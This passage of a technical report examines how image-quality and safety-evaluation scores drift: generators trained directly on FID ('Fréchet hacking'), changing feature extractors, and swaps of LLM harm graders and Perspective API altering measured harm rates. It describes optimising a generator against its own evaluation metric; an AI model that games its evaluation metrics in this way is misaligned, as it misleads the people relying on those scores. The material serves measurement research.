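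A generator can pick up the class profile by accident, even in an honest evaluation where nobody would select images this way. Projected FastGAN is a face generator trained against a network pretrained on ImageNet. Sauer and colleagues, who developed the approach, found in 2021 that people rated its faces as worse and less varied than StyleGAN2's. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared the two at roughly equal FID and saw many more distorted faces from Projected FastGAN. The CLIP distance was consistent with the human ratings.

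FID is still useful. A very high value is a fairly reliable sign that training failed, and a falling value is a good sign that a run is making progress. When a small change to one design lowers FID, it generally improves the images too. The risk of a misleading comparison is greatest when the generators differ in architecture or training method, and successive models often differ in both.

### Scores better than those of real photographs

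ImageNet comes with 50,000 validation photographs that generators normally don't train on. In *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) scored these photographs against the training set and got an FID of 1.68. When they re-scored published generators with the same code, REPA-E got 1.17 and BAR-L got 1.01.

Like the held-out bedroom photographs in the previous section, the validation photographs show roughly what a perfect generator would score, here 1.68. At a lower FID, the mean and covariance of the generated features match the training set better than those of new photographs do, but the generated pictures don't necessarily look more real than photographs. Below 1.68, a further drop in FID is no longer by itself evidence that the images have become more realistic.

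Yang and colleagues tested this by showing seventeen participants pairs of image grids, each with nine pictures of the same class, and asking which grid had higher visual fidelity. The participants cast 2,929 valid votes. They still preferred the validation photographs to images from the most successful generator, which had an FID of 0.77.

### Training on the distance itself

That generator reached 0.77 because Yang and colleagues had trained it on Fréchet distances. *Backpropagating through Fréchet Inception Distance* had already used FID as a training objective in 2020, and reported scores against validation images because the training images were part of the objective. The approach was hard to scale up because a reliable FID needs tens of thousands of images, while a training step usually handles about a thousand at most.

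Yang and colleagues' method, FD-loss, estimates the distance from many more images than it uses to adjust the generator at each step. The program keeps the features of the most recent 50,000 or so generated images, or a running average of their statistics. At each step, the generator makes 1,024 new images, and the program updates the statistics, computes the distance, and adjusts the generator using only the new images' effect on that distance. The real images enter the calculation only as a precomputed mean and covariance. In 50 passes, the FID of a small generator called pMF-B fell from 3.31 to 0.81. Larger models reached 0.72.

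The method works with any feature extractor, so Yang and colleagues trained copies of pMF-B with different ones. To make the results comparable, they divided each distance by the validation photographs' distance with the same extractor. A ratio of 1 means that the generated images are as close to the training set as real photographs are. The extractors in the table include DINOv2, which learned from unlabelled images, SigLIP2, which learned from images with text, and MAE, which learned to fill in missing parts of images.

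| Extractor used for training | FID | DINOv2 ratio | CLIP ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original pMF-B) | 3.31 | 10.13 | 23.30 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.81 | 7.52 | 21.07 |
| DINOv2 | 4.89 | 2.11 | 15.83 |
| MAE | 6.42 | 5.30 | 13.19 |
| SigLIP2 | 7.71 | 4.27 | 10.84 |
| SigLIP2, Inception-v3 and MAE | 0.94 | 4.65 | 9.81 |
| Real validation photographs | 1.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

CLIP is the most independent check here because none of these copies was trained on it. Training on Inception features cut FID by three quarters but the CLIP ratio by only a tenth. Training on SigLIP2 features more than doubled FID but halved the CLIP ratio. Yang and colleagues think the copies trained on newer extractors have better object structure than the one with the lowest FID, but they base this on their own inspection of sample images. The voters preferred generators trained on the three-extractor combination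 to the original models, but they didn't compare any other trained versions.

Too much of this training makes the pictures worse. In a stress test, Yang and colleagues used a learning rate 100 times higher than normal and deliberately pushed up Inception-based scores. The FID was 2.09, still better than the original 3.31, but the pictures had obvious faults and unnatural colours. The average ratio over six extractors rose from 13.70 to 50.66.

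In *AdvFD*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call this *Fréchet hacking* and demonstrate it more simply. They left the generator pMF-B unchanged and added a single computed noise pattern to all its images. The noise was clearly visible, yet it improved FID from 3.31 to 2.56. They also tracked another generator, JiT-B, while it trained on Inception features. Between steps 50,000 and 75,000, its Inception ratio improved by 29.4%, but its CLIP ratio got 8.5% worse.

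As a remedy, Gao and colleagues add an extractor that keeps learning during training, so that the generator can't keep exploiting the weaknesses of a fixed one. Compared with FD-loss alone, this lowered average ratios over several frozen extractors by 32% to 41% on two generators. A changing extractor would be useless for measuring a trend, however, because each update would change the scale.

FD-loss spread quickly. By October 2026, *Are We Overthinking One-Step Generation?* (2026) had used it to refine a new type of generator, and *Efficient Fréchet Distributional Decoder Alignment for Latent Generative Models* (2026) had applied the approach to the decoder, the part of a generator that turns its internal code into pixels. Anyone who plots FID over several years now has to check whether each generator trained on the Inception features that FID uses. If it did, an improvement from 3.3 to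 0.8 probably means much less than it otherwise would. A second feature extractor that wasn't used in training can show whether the improvement extends beyond Inception.

### Changing the feature extractor

Replacing Inception addresses its dependence on ImageNet classes, and the limited human evidence here favours doing so. Human judgments of Projected FastGAN matched the CLIP-based results. People also preferred real photographs to the generator with an FID of 0.77. The average ratio over six extractors gives the same order, but FID doesn't. These two comparisons are reasons to distrust Inception on its own, but they don't show whether CLIP or DINOv2 is the better replacement.

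Changing the feature extractor always changes the scale of the Fréchet distance. *GPIC* compares 50,000 real test images with a reference set of a million others from the same collection, and reports a distance of about 0.7 with Inception features and 7.4 with DINOv2 features. No fixed factor converts one scale to another. In Kynkäänniemi and colleagues' results, the CLIP distance for StyleGAN2's faces is about half the FID (2.76 against 5.30), while for cats it is slightly higher (8.94 against 8.25).

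Papers also need to state which version of the extractor they used. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues used the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP, and Yang and colleagues used the larger ViT-L/14, so their "CLIP" distances are on different scales. A team that changes extractor has to rescore its older generators, as it would after switching to KID.

Pathology offers a detailed test of this problem. Researchers there often replace Inception with networks trained on microscope images of tissue. *HistoFID* (Bhat, Lalwani and colleagues, 2026) compares Inception with five such networks on tiles, which are small square images cut from breast-tissue slides. For each network, the paper first measures the distance between two separate halves of one collection, with 25,000 tiles in each half. Because the halves share a source, this distance mostly reflects sampling error. The paper calls it the network's floor and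 divides other distances by it.

| Network | Floor | Distance to a second collection, as a multiple of the floor |
|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 5.9 | 16.6 |
| Inception-v3 | 8.5 | 16.3 |
| CONCH | 14.7 | 17.4 |
| UNI2-h | 35.9 | 7.8 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 123.7 | 7.3 |
| Virchow2 | 175.2 | 7.6 |

The floors differ by a factor of 30, so a raw distance of 100 could be a large difference with Phikon-v2 and less than sampling error with Virchow2. Bhat and colleagues report that dividing by the floor reduced the spread between networks, relative to the average, by 89% for comparisons within the collection and by 58% for comparisons between the two collections. The 58% is the better measure of the improvement, because a within-collection comparison divides one distance between samples from the same source by another, which should give about 1 with any network.

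Even after this calibration, the distance to the second collection is about twice as large with three of the networks as with the other three. The networks are also sensitive to different changes, so rescaling their distances can't make them measure the same property. Among six image alterations from Bhat and colleagues' set, strong JPEG compression had the largest effect on Prov-GigaPath's features. For CONCH, the same compression had only a quarter of the effect of random speckles.

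The ratio also depends on the number of images. Suppose the true distance is 100 and sampling error adds 10 with 25,000 tiles, so the ratio is 110/10, or 11. With 50,000 tiles, the error is about 5 and the ratio is 105/5, or 21. For this reason, Bhat and colleagues use the same sample size in all their comparisons, and anyone who continues such a series has to use that size too.

They also tested two generators of tissue images, PixCell-256 and CytoSyn. They state in the abstract that the split between the two groups of networks decides which generator looks more realistic, but the detailed results don't support this well. CytoSyn had the better ratio with five of the six networks, and the networks differed most clearly within one group. In that group, the ratios with CONCH were 1.42 for CytoSyn and 2.52 for PixCell-256, while the two generators' ratios were close with Inception and Phikon-v2.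 The choice of network strongly affected the size of CytoSyn's lead and reversed it in at most one case. The comparison was also uneven, because only PixCell-256 received guidance about what to generate.

### Removing unwanted content from image generators

Safety researchers also use FID when studying concept removal, which alters an image generator so that it no longer produces certain content, such as nudity. They typically want to know whether the content is gone, which a learned detector can measure, and whether the generator's other images are still good, which they often measure with FID.

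*ScaleErasure* (2026) used 500 images per FID value during tuning and 10,000 for the main results. Inception produces 2,048 features, so 500 images are too few to estimate a full covariance matrix. The researchers therefore repeated the tuning comparisons with 10,000 images and found the same trends. Over the range of one setting, for example, FID fell from 4.56 to 2.60. The absolute values differed between the two sample sizes, but the larger sample supported the same tuning decisions.

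Class matching also complicates the evaluation of concept removal. If the removed content often appears with particular objects or clothes, removing it successfully also changes the class profile of the images. FID could then rise even though each remaining picture is as good as before. A distance computed with CLIP features, and a separate comparison on prompts unrelated to the removed content, would help distinguish this effect from a real loss of quality.

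The detector's threshold can change how successful the removal appears. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 images from the original generator contain nudity, and 30 of 1,000 do after the removal, a true reduction of 90%. At a low threshold, a detector might catch 95% of these images and wrongly flag 5% of the others. It would flag 320 images before and 77 after, a reduction of 76%. At a higher threshold, it might catch only 70% and wrongly flag 1%. It would then flag 217 before and 31 after, a reduction of 86%. A team that raised the threshold between two versions of its method could report a 10-point improvement even if the images were the same.

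## What changes when a language-model grader is replaced

Providers of language-model graders release new versions every few months and withdraw old ones, so a developer who wants to add this year's model to last year's safety chart may no longer have the grader that scored last year's model. Four studies from 2026 measured how scores change when a new version replaces an old one. Some new versions were stricter, others were more lenient, and one gave almost every item the same score. The items were research proposals, student essays, conference papers and general chatbot answers, not possibly harmful responses. A few other studies compared safety graders directly and also found large differences between versions.

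### From one response to a harm rate

Suppose someone asks a model for a phishing email, and the response gives several paragraphs of warnings and then a usable email. The choice of grader model is only one of many factors that determine whether the response counts as harmful.

One setting is how much of the response the grader receives. *SafeStart* (2026), a study of a more efficient way to run large models, used two safety classifiers. Meta's Llama Guard 3 received up to 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each response, while the classifier from HarmBench, a benchmark of 400 harmful requests, received up to 512. If the usable email starts at token 600, only Llama Guard 3 receives it.

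The wording of the grading prompt also affects measured harm rates. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote twelve grading prompts with the same definition of harm and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 use each one to grade the same set of responses from six models to the HarmBench requests. DeepSeek V3's harm rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the prompt, while GPT-4.1's stayed between 3.2% and 5.2%. GLM-5's rate was 21.1% with a prompt addressed to a "seasoned content safety specialist" and 7.9% with one addressed to a "senior AI safety evaluator", though the two prompts also differ in other wording. Switching from a prompt that checks a response claim by claim to one that asks for an overall verdict raised DeepSeek V3's rate from 15.3% to 29.0% but lowered MiniMax M2's from 2.6% to 0.5%.

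Requests for copyrighted text account for most of this variation. Their harm rate varied by 39.6 points across the prompts, and no other category varied by more than 5.4. The rate for chemical and biological requests varied by 4.3 points, which is still a lot for a category that averages 5.5%. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment can't show which prompt was most accurate.

Some of a grader's instructions may come from software that the evaluators didn't write. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, had Claude models review research papers through Anthropic's program Claude Code, which adds its own system prompt. When Guo replaced that prompt with a single line, Claude Opus 4.6's share of favourable ratings fell from 82% to 57%, but all 24 of Claude Opus 5.5's ratings stayed the same.

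The evaluation script has to name the grader model, either by a *snapshot*, which refers to one fixed version, or by an *alias*, which the provider can point at a new version. A script that uses an alias can run unchanged for a year and use several different graders without anyone noticing. Jigsaw likewise retrained Perspective API without changing its name.

A snapshot is safer, but users can't inspect the weights behind it, and the provider can withdraw it. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, checked for changes by having every grader score the same twelve essays at three points during the study. Claude Sonnet 4 could not score any of the twelve at a later check because the study's account had lost access to it. Users can be sure the weights stay the same only if they have downloaded them.

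Replacing a grader can also change the decoding settings. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and at temperature 0 the program always takes the most likely one. At higher temperatures it chooses partly at random, so the grader can label a borderline response harmful in one run and harmless in the next. Sunkavalli compared temperatures of 0.7 and 0 and attributed between 38% and 100% of the run-to-run variation, depending on the grader, to the higher temperature. The average scores moved by at most 9 points on a scale of 0 to 1,000.

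Even at temperature 0, the same weights don't always give the same output. Servers process requests in batches, and the make-up of a batch can affect how the hardware rounds its sums. When two tokens are almost equally likely, rounding can change which one the model picks. *SafeStart* reports run-to-run variation in a tested model, not a grader. GPT-OSS gave no final answer to 3 of 1,416 prompts in one run and to between 6 and 9 in reruns with the prompts in a different order.

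A parser turns the grader's output into a label. *SafeStart* counted a response as unsafe if Llama Guard's output began with "unsafe". It counted unreadable outputs as safe, but only one of 213,816 was unreadable. Zhang asked for longer, structured output and excluded the 4.6% of grades that had parsing errors.

Excluding responses whose grades can't be parsed could bias the measured harm rate if the grader tends to fail on harmful responses, for example because it refuses to discuss them. Suppose 100 of 1,000 responses are harmful, the grader is otherwise perfect, and the parser can't read 46 of its outputs. If the failures are equally common among harmful and harmless responses, the measured rate is still about 10%. If they all occur on harmful responses, it is 54 of 954, or 5.7%. A new grader version that only followed the output format better would then nearly double the measured harm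 rate.

Unless a grader's raw text is saved, nobody can work out later how the parser turned it into verdicts. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had pairs of graders debate which of two answers was better. For one pair, accuracy rose by 32 percentage points between the opening and final verdicts. But the parser had recorded every unreadable opening verdict as a vote for answer A, and the raw text hadn't been stored, so the researchers don't attribute the gain to the debate.

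If the grader gives a number or an intermediate category, someone has to decide which results count as harmful. For example, Nvidia's Aegis Guard has a category called "needs caution". According to *GuardReasoner* (2025), the defensive version of Aegis Guard treats it as harmful and the permissive version treats it as harmless.

The last step is to average over all responses. Copyright requests make up 100 of HarmBench's 400, so the category most sensitive to the grading prompt has a quarter of the weight in the overall rate. Averaging removes most of the random variation from temperature and batching, but it doesn't remove a consistent shift caused by a new prompt, model or parser.

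### Origin, order and resolution

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Guijia Zhang and Harry Yang describe what a new model version can do to the scores. They write the score that version v gives to item x as

s_v(x) = g_v(w_v · z(x) + b_v)

Here z(x) is a list of assessments on separate criteria, such as the soundness and novelty of a research proposal. The weights w set how much each criterion counts, and b is added to every item's total. The function g converts the total to the reported scale. It is increasing, so a higher total always gives a higher score.

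If only b changes, the *origin* of the scale moves. Every item's score rises or falls by the same amount before conversion to the reported scale, and the items keep their order. If w changes, some criteria count for more than before, and the *order* of the items can change. If g becomes flatter, items that used to get different scores get nearly the same one, and the scale loses *resolution*.

Take three responses with harm scores from 1 to 10, where a score of 6 or more counts as harmful:

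| Grader | Response A | Response B | Response C | Mean | Counted as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 2 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 1 of 3 |
| New version, origin moved | 3 | 6 | 9 | 6 | 2 of 3 |
| New version, order changed | 5 | 2 | 8 | 5 | 1 of 3 |
| New version, resolution lost | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 of 3 |

In this example, the mean changes only when the origin moves, so a team that checks a new grader by comparing means would miss the other two problems. Losing resolution can also change the mean. If the version without resolution had scored every response 7, the mean would have risen by 2 points, but subtracting 2 from each score wouldn't restore the differences between the responses.

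Replacing a grader can reverse a trend if the new grader ranks responses in a different order. Suppose the old grader scores response A at 2 for harm and response B at 5, and the new grader swaps those scores. If the older model's responses are mostly like A and the newer model's are mostly like B, measured harm rises from about 2 to 5 under the old grader but falls from about 5 to 2 under the new one.

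Zhang and Yang advise correcting the scores if the new grader has only shifted them all by a constant, re-scoring the old items if it ranks items in a different order, and not using the new grader if it distinguishes less finely between items. They propose a test of about 200 calls on anchor items to tell which of these has happened.

### Three replacements with downloaded weights

Zhang and Yang tested three cases in which one version of an open-model grader replaced another. They downloaded both versions, recorded exactly which weights they had, and kept the prompt and decoding settings the same. The proposals came from a set of 348 research proposals derived from machine-learning conference submissions. Each grader scored 48 anchor proposals, including 12 chosen as clean and 12 chosen as flawed, and 220 others (300 for Mistral).

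The table gives the changes in standard deviations (SD) of the scores. The separation column shows the difference between the average scores of the clean and flawed anchors.

| Replacement | Change on the anchors | Change on the wider pool | Separation, old and new | Share of the top 30% that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 1.88, 3.17 | 37% |
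| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter | 1.00, 3.92 | 39% |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 0.73, 0.24 | 59% |

The new version of Qwen was about a third of a standard deviation more lenient than the old one on both sets, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

The Gemma result is less certain. On the wider pool, the 95% interval runs from 0.03 more lenient to 0.26 stricter, so there may have been no average change. But Gemma 4 was 0.80 SD stricter on the third of the proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest and 0.43 SD more lenient on the third they had rated highest. It also separated clean anchors from flawed ones much better than Gemma 3 did. Some of the disagreement between the versions may therefore be an improvement, but their scores still don't form a continuous series.

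Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the pool the same score, but its written comments were still specific to each proposal. When the prompt asked only for a list of defects, it listed more for the flawed anchors than for the clean ones. Changing the temperature didn't make the scores more informative. Rewording the prompt raised the spread of scores on the anchors from 0.31 to 0.53, compared with 0.94 for the old version. The new version still gave useful scores on 48 code-review items, so the failure came from a particular combination of weights, prompt and task. A team that had tested the new model only on code would have missed it.

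The 59% for Mistral overstates the effect of replacing the grader, because selections also change when the same version scores the pool twice. Zhang and Yang had each grader score the pool twice with the same version and found that replacing the version changed more of the selection than rescoring did, by 12 percentage points for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral. Most of the change for Mistral would probably have occurred without a replacement, while nearly all of the change for Gemma came from the new version.

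A new version of a grader might score differently simply because it knows more about the subject. To test this, Zhang and Yang gave the old and new versions of Qwen and Gemma the same list of facts about each proposal. The gap between the versions barely changed, and they could rule out an effect of 0.14 SD or more. The list contained no evaluation and covered few of the defects reviewers had found, so expert notes might have had a larger effect.

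### Hosted graders

Most developers call a hosted model as their grader instead of downloading one. A difference between two hosted versions can come from the weights, the serving software or both. Zhang and Yang also tested two pairs of hosted models. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 SD stricter than GPT-5.4 on the anchors and 0.73 SD stricter on the pool. DeepSeek's pro model was 0.42 SD more lenient than its flash model on the anchors.

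A July 2026 audit by Yang and colleagues seems at first to contradict these results. They compared four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive hosted releases of MiniMax, from M2 to M2.7. They had each model choose the better of two answers on three datasets and checked its choices against a reference. Accuracy changed by at most 2.2 percentage points between consecutive MiniMax releases, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Between consecutive Qwen3 sizes, accuracy clearly improved only from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, and only on two of the datasets.

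Two equally accurate graders can still give different grades. If each gets 90% of the items right, they can disagree on up to 20% of them when they make different mistakes. Pairwise choices also can't reveal a uniform shift in scores, because a new version that would score every answer one point higher would still choose the same answer from each pair. The MiniMax result is therefore reassuring for someone who uses the grader to pick winners, but it provides little evidence about a rate based on absolute scores.

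Sunkavalli's August 2026 audit used absolute scores, with twelve hosted graders each marking 977 Portuguese student essays three times on a scale from 0 to 1,000. On average, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 45 points more than Sonnet 4, and Sonnet 4.6 gave 133 points less than Sonnet 4.5. In the other three replacements, the average fell by 19 points from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6, rose by 125 from Amazon's Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite, and fell by 71 from Llama 3.3 to Llama 4. All five changes were larger than chance would explain. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would have seen marks fall by about three quarters of a standard deviation even if its students' writing had not changed.

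The usual check on an automatic grader, its correlation with human scores, would not have revealed this. Correlation ignores how high the scores are overall, and it was nearly the same for Sonnet 4.5 (0.51) and Sonnet 4.6 (0.53). Quadratically weighted kappa, which also accounts for the level of the scores, fell from 0.36 to 0.25.

The largest changes come from Guo's peer-review study of November 2026. Twenty hosted models reviewed papers submitted to ICLR 2027, a machine-learning conference, and rated them from 1 (clear rejection) to 4 (clear acceptance). On 183 randomly drawn papers, Claude Opus 4.6 rated 62% at 3 or 4, while Opus 5.5 rated 10% that high. Opus 5.5 gave a 1 or 2 to 95 papers that Opus 4.6 had rated 3 or 4, and no paper moved the other way. On 60 papers, the share rated 3 or 4 fell from 68% with Gemini 3.8 Flash to 15% with Gemini 4 Hydrogen. When the same model was rerun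 on about two dozen papers, at most five moved between the lower two ratings and the upper two. Telling the models that about 30% of submissions are accepted didn't close the gap between the two Opus versions, which was 79 percentage points with that instruction.

Opus 4.6 and 5.5 still ranked papers similarly. When Guo asked them where each paper stood among all submissions, their answers on 57 papers had a correlation of 0.73. Their shares of favourable ratings nevertheless differed by 44 percentage points. The gap could be this large because nearly every rating was next to the cutoff between favourable and unfavourable. In 473 of the 475 reviews in the main sample, the twenty models gave a 2 or a 3.

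To find out where the drop came from, Guo removed the scores and recommendations from the reviews and had each Opus version rate both its own critiques and the other's. On 79 papers, the share of favourable ratings was 35 percentage points lower for Opus 5.5's critiques than for Opus 4.6's, averaged over the two raters. The gap was the same when a third model, GPT-6.1 Sol, rated the critiques. A safety grader that writes out its reasons before giving a label could shift in the same way, but nobody has run this experiment on harmful responses.

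Newer versions of a grader aren't reliably stricter. Guo compared ratings across eleven changes from one version to the next. Six changes lowered the share of favourable ratings by at least 25 percentage points, and the other five shifted it by 12 or less. Among both the essay graders and the downloaded models, some newer versions were stricter and others were more lenient.

Newer models aren't reliably more accurate graders. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) had successive models judge whether documents were relevant to a search. With one prompt, Gemini Flash agreed best with the reference labels in version 3.6 and then got worse in 3.7 and 3.8. With another prompt, the 3.x versions were about equally good. In *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026), which had models look for faults in software requirements, GPT-5 found far more faults than GPT-4o, but its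 median false positive rate rose from 15% to 24%. In a safety grader, the same change would add 9 points to the measured harm rate of a model that produced no harmful outputs.

A harm rate is also the share of items on one side of a threshold, so it could jump as the peer-review ratings did if many responses lay close to the grader's threshold. But many responses to dangerous requests are plain refusals, which should be far from that threshold. Zhang's results on grading prompts are consistent with this, since the rate varied most for copyright requests, where people can reasonably disagree about what is harmful. A new grader therefore probably changes a safety score by less than 50 points in most cases, but that is a guess based on essays, proposals and peer review.

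### Llama Guard, HarmBench and StrongREJECT

Llama Guard provides the best direct evidence on safety graders. Meta has released several generations of it, and the base model can change between them. The first generation is built on Llama 2 and the second on Llama 3. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) tested three generations on the same labelled HarmBench responses. The last column of the table uses the formula for a measured rate to calculate the rate each generation would give on a set in which 10% of the responses are truly harmful.

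| Grader | True positive rate | False positive rate | Measured rate if 10% are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1 | 53.0% | 12.9% | 16.9% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 78.5% | 19.3% | 25.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 96.3% | 35.3% | 41.4% |

Each generation of the grader caught more of the harmful responses than the one before it, but also flagged more of the harmless ones. If the error rates were the same on a developer's own data, upgrading from the first generation to the third would more than double the measured harm rate on identical responses.

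*When in Doubt, Cascade* (2024) tested whether graders can tell biased text from text that merely mentions bias. Replacing Llama Guard 1 with Llama Guard 2 lowered the false positive rate from 12.2% to 4.4% but raised the share of missed cases from 20.0% to 26.7%. The average of the two error rates hardly changed (16.1% and 15.6%), so a team that looked only at the average would have missed the shift. The same upgrade made the grader flag text less often on this test and more often on HarmBench. The percentages suggest a small test, with perhaps 90 texts of each kind.

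*Poly-Guard* (2025) tested Llama Guard models on requests, some of which violate the rules of FINRA, the body that regulates American brokers. Llama Guard 1 flagged 4% of the violating requests and none of the others. Llama Guard 2 flagged about 80% of each kind. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 flagged 41% of the violating requests and 48% of the others. A grader that flags harmless items more often than harmful ones makes a real fall in violations look like a rise. FINRA's rules are very different from the general hazards that safety graders usually deal with, so these figures mainly show the risk of using such a grader in a new field without testing it.

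The name "Llama Guard 3" covers several graders, including a version with 1 billion parameters and a compressed copy of that version for phones. *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (2024) reports that, in Meta's own tests in English, the compressed copy produced fewer false positives than the uncompressed version and scored higher on a combined measure of precision and recall. A report therefore has to give the grader's size and format as well as its generation.

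All three generations of Llama Guard also react to the request when they should be grading the response. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models* replaced every response with a single space, which can't be harmful. When the request was unsafe, the average probability given to the response being safe was 29% for Llama Guard 1, 21.5% for Llama Guard 2 and 16.4% for Llama Guard 3, so the problem got worse with each generation. It can affect real evaluations, because tested models sometimes return nothing. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) re-scored 5,040 stored outputs with Llama Guard 3, which labeled 45% of the empty responses unsafe. The paper therefore counted every empty response as safe. Even then, a difference between model families that had appeared with a Qwen grader became much weaker. The paper attributes this mainly to the graders' different definitions,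 because the Qwen grader flagged instructions that would help someone do harm, while Llama Guard 3 flagged any response that touched on dangerous content, including some refusals.

There is less evidence on general-purpose models as safety graders. In *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026), GLM-5.1, 5.2 and 5.3 each graded 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. They caught 89%, 81% and 88% of the harmful requests and wrongly stopped 12%, 9% and 12% of the harmless ones. With so few requests, these differences could easily be due to chance.

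HarmBench has two classifiers, one built on Llama 2 and one on Mistral. They are alternatives rather than successive versions, but a team could easily swap one for the other. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models* compared how well each classifier's confidence matched its accuracy. On HarmBench's own responses, the average gap was about the same, at 15 points for the Llama version and 13 for the Mistral version. On WildGuardTest, it was 53 points for the Llama version and 26 for the Mistral version. Similar calibration on the benchmark two graders were built for therefore doesn't show that they are interchangeable on other benchmarks.

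StrongREJECT also comes in two forms: a rubric and a downloadable Gemma model trained to reproduce the rubric's overall scores. *TamperBench* (2026) used both to score models after attempts to undo their safety training, and the main patterns largely agreed. For example, with both graders, post-trained Qwen3 models scored lower than the corresponding base models at all four sizes. This supports using the Gemma model to rank groups of models, but it doesn't show that the two forms give the same absolute scores. They may also share errors, because the Gemma model was trained on the rubric's scores.

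*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares human labels with the results of six graders, including HarmBench's classifier and StrongREJECT, but these are different methods, not successive versions of one grader. No published study appears to have run StrongREJECT's rubric on GPT-4o-mini and then on its successors with the same responses. No one seems to have repeated Zhang and Yang's experiment with human-labelled harmful responses either. The error rates in the Llama Guard comparisons show whether the graders became more or less inclined to flag text, but not how often two generations disagree about the same response. A team that moves a StrongREJECT series to a newer grading model therefore has to measure the change for itself, using responses it has kept from the older systems.

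## A hosted toxicity scorer that was retrained and then shut down

Perspective API, Jigsaw's toxicity scorer, provides evidence of evaluator drift in a safety metric. Researchers used it to compare language models for years while Jigsaw retrained it, and Jigsaw is closing the service on 31 December 2026.

### From a score to a toxic label

Perspective scores each text for toxicity and other attributes, such as insult, threat and profanity, but most researchers keep only the toxicity score, which runs from 0 to 1. To count toxic texts, they usually use a cut-off of 0.5, so a rise from 0.49 to 0.51 is enough to make a text count as toxic.

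Researchers disagree about what these scores mean. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) treats them as probabilities of toxicity because Jigsaw had calibrated them. *aiXamine* (2025), which describes a platform for testing language models, takes a score of 0.7 to mean that 7 in 10 human moderators would call the text toxic. Hartmann and colleagues reject both readings because Jigsaw normalised the scores on a set of texts, half of which were toxic. Even if the scores are correct probabilities for that set, they are too high for ordinary text. In a collection where only 5% of texts are toxic, a text with a score of 0.5 would have about a 5% chance of being toxic, and one with a score of 0.7 about an 11% chance.

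Hartmann and colleagues also report that the service scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from its published documentation. This hardly matters for the one-line outputs in early toxicity benchmarks, but the service would miss any abuse that appeared later in a long chatbot answer.

### RealToxicityPrompts and HELM

Gehman and colleagues built the RealToxicityPrompts dataset to test how easily language models produce toxic text. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages linked on Reddit, 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's toxicity scale, and cut each sentence in half. The first half is the prompt, which the tested model continues 25 times, generating up to 20 tokens each time. Perspective then scores the continuations.

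Gehman and colleagues reported two measures. *Expected maximum toxicity* is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over the prompts. *Toxicity probability* is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation is toxic. GPT-3's toxicity probability was 87% on toxic prompts and 50% on non-toxic ones. The results depend on Perspective at every stage where they used it, which was to choose the sentences, to sort the prompts into toxic and non-toxic, and to score the continuations. In a small check, their own judgments agreed with Perspective's on 88% of 100 web documents but on only 80% of 100 texts written by GPT-2.

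HELM, a benchmark that runs many language models through the same tests, adopted RealToxicityPrompts. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), which introduced HELM, chose Perspective over newer and possibly better detectors because researchers had already studied its limitations thoroughly. HELM's main toxicity measure is the *toxic fraction*, the share of continuations that count as toxic. HELM uses 5 continuations per prompt, while the original procedure uses 25. It also counts identical toxic continuations only once but still divides by 5, so a model that wrote the same toxic sentence five times would get 20%, not 100%. Because of these differences, HELM's values don't belong in a series with values from the original procedure.

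HELM's maintainers add new models over time and keep the old results. A single ranking can therefore contain scores from several versions of Perspective.

### The same texts, scored again in 2023

In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues (2023) re-scored RealToxicityPrompts with Perspective in February 2023 and found that the number of toxic prompts had dropped from 21,744 to 11,676. The paper's text describes this as a 49% fall, a figure that Hartmann and colleagues repeat, but the counts in its table imply 46%. The new scores also affected the dataset's design, because only about 5,000 of the 25,000 full sentences originally in the top quarter of the scale now scored that high.

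Some of the changes look like corrections. The score for a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for the start of a sentence about arthropods fell from 0.84 to 0.11. Another 232 prompts were newly scored as toxic, and the largest increases were mostly for prompts with swearwords inside longer words. These are the most extreme cases, and there were no human labels for checking whether the newer version was more accurate overall.

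Gehman and colleagues described the 2020 scorer as a convolutional neural network. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) presented the next version, a single multilingual model that reads text character by character. The new design may explain part of the shift, but Jigsaw kept no public changelog that could confirm this. It announced some updates in an online group, where it warned users that scores could also change without notice.

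In April 2023, when HELM had been public for about six months, Pozzobon and colleagues re-scored the stored continuations of its 37 models. On toxic prompts, the toxic fraction changed for 13 models, which led to 24 changes in rank because a model that moves also displaces others. The toxic fraction for OpenAI's text-curie-001 fell from 10.7% to 9.0%, and the model moved from 35th place to 23rd (first is least toxic). Models that HELM had added recently kept their scores, as one would expect if Jigsaw had updated the scorer after the older models were added.

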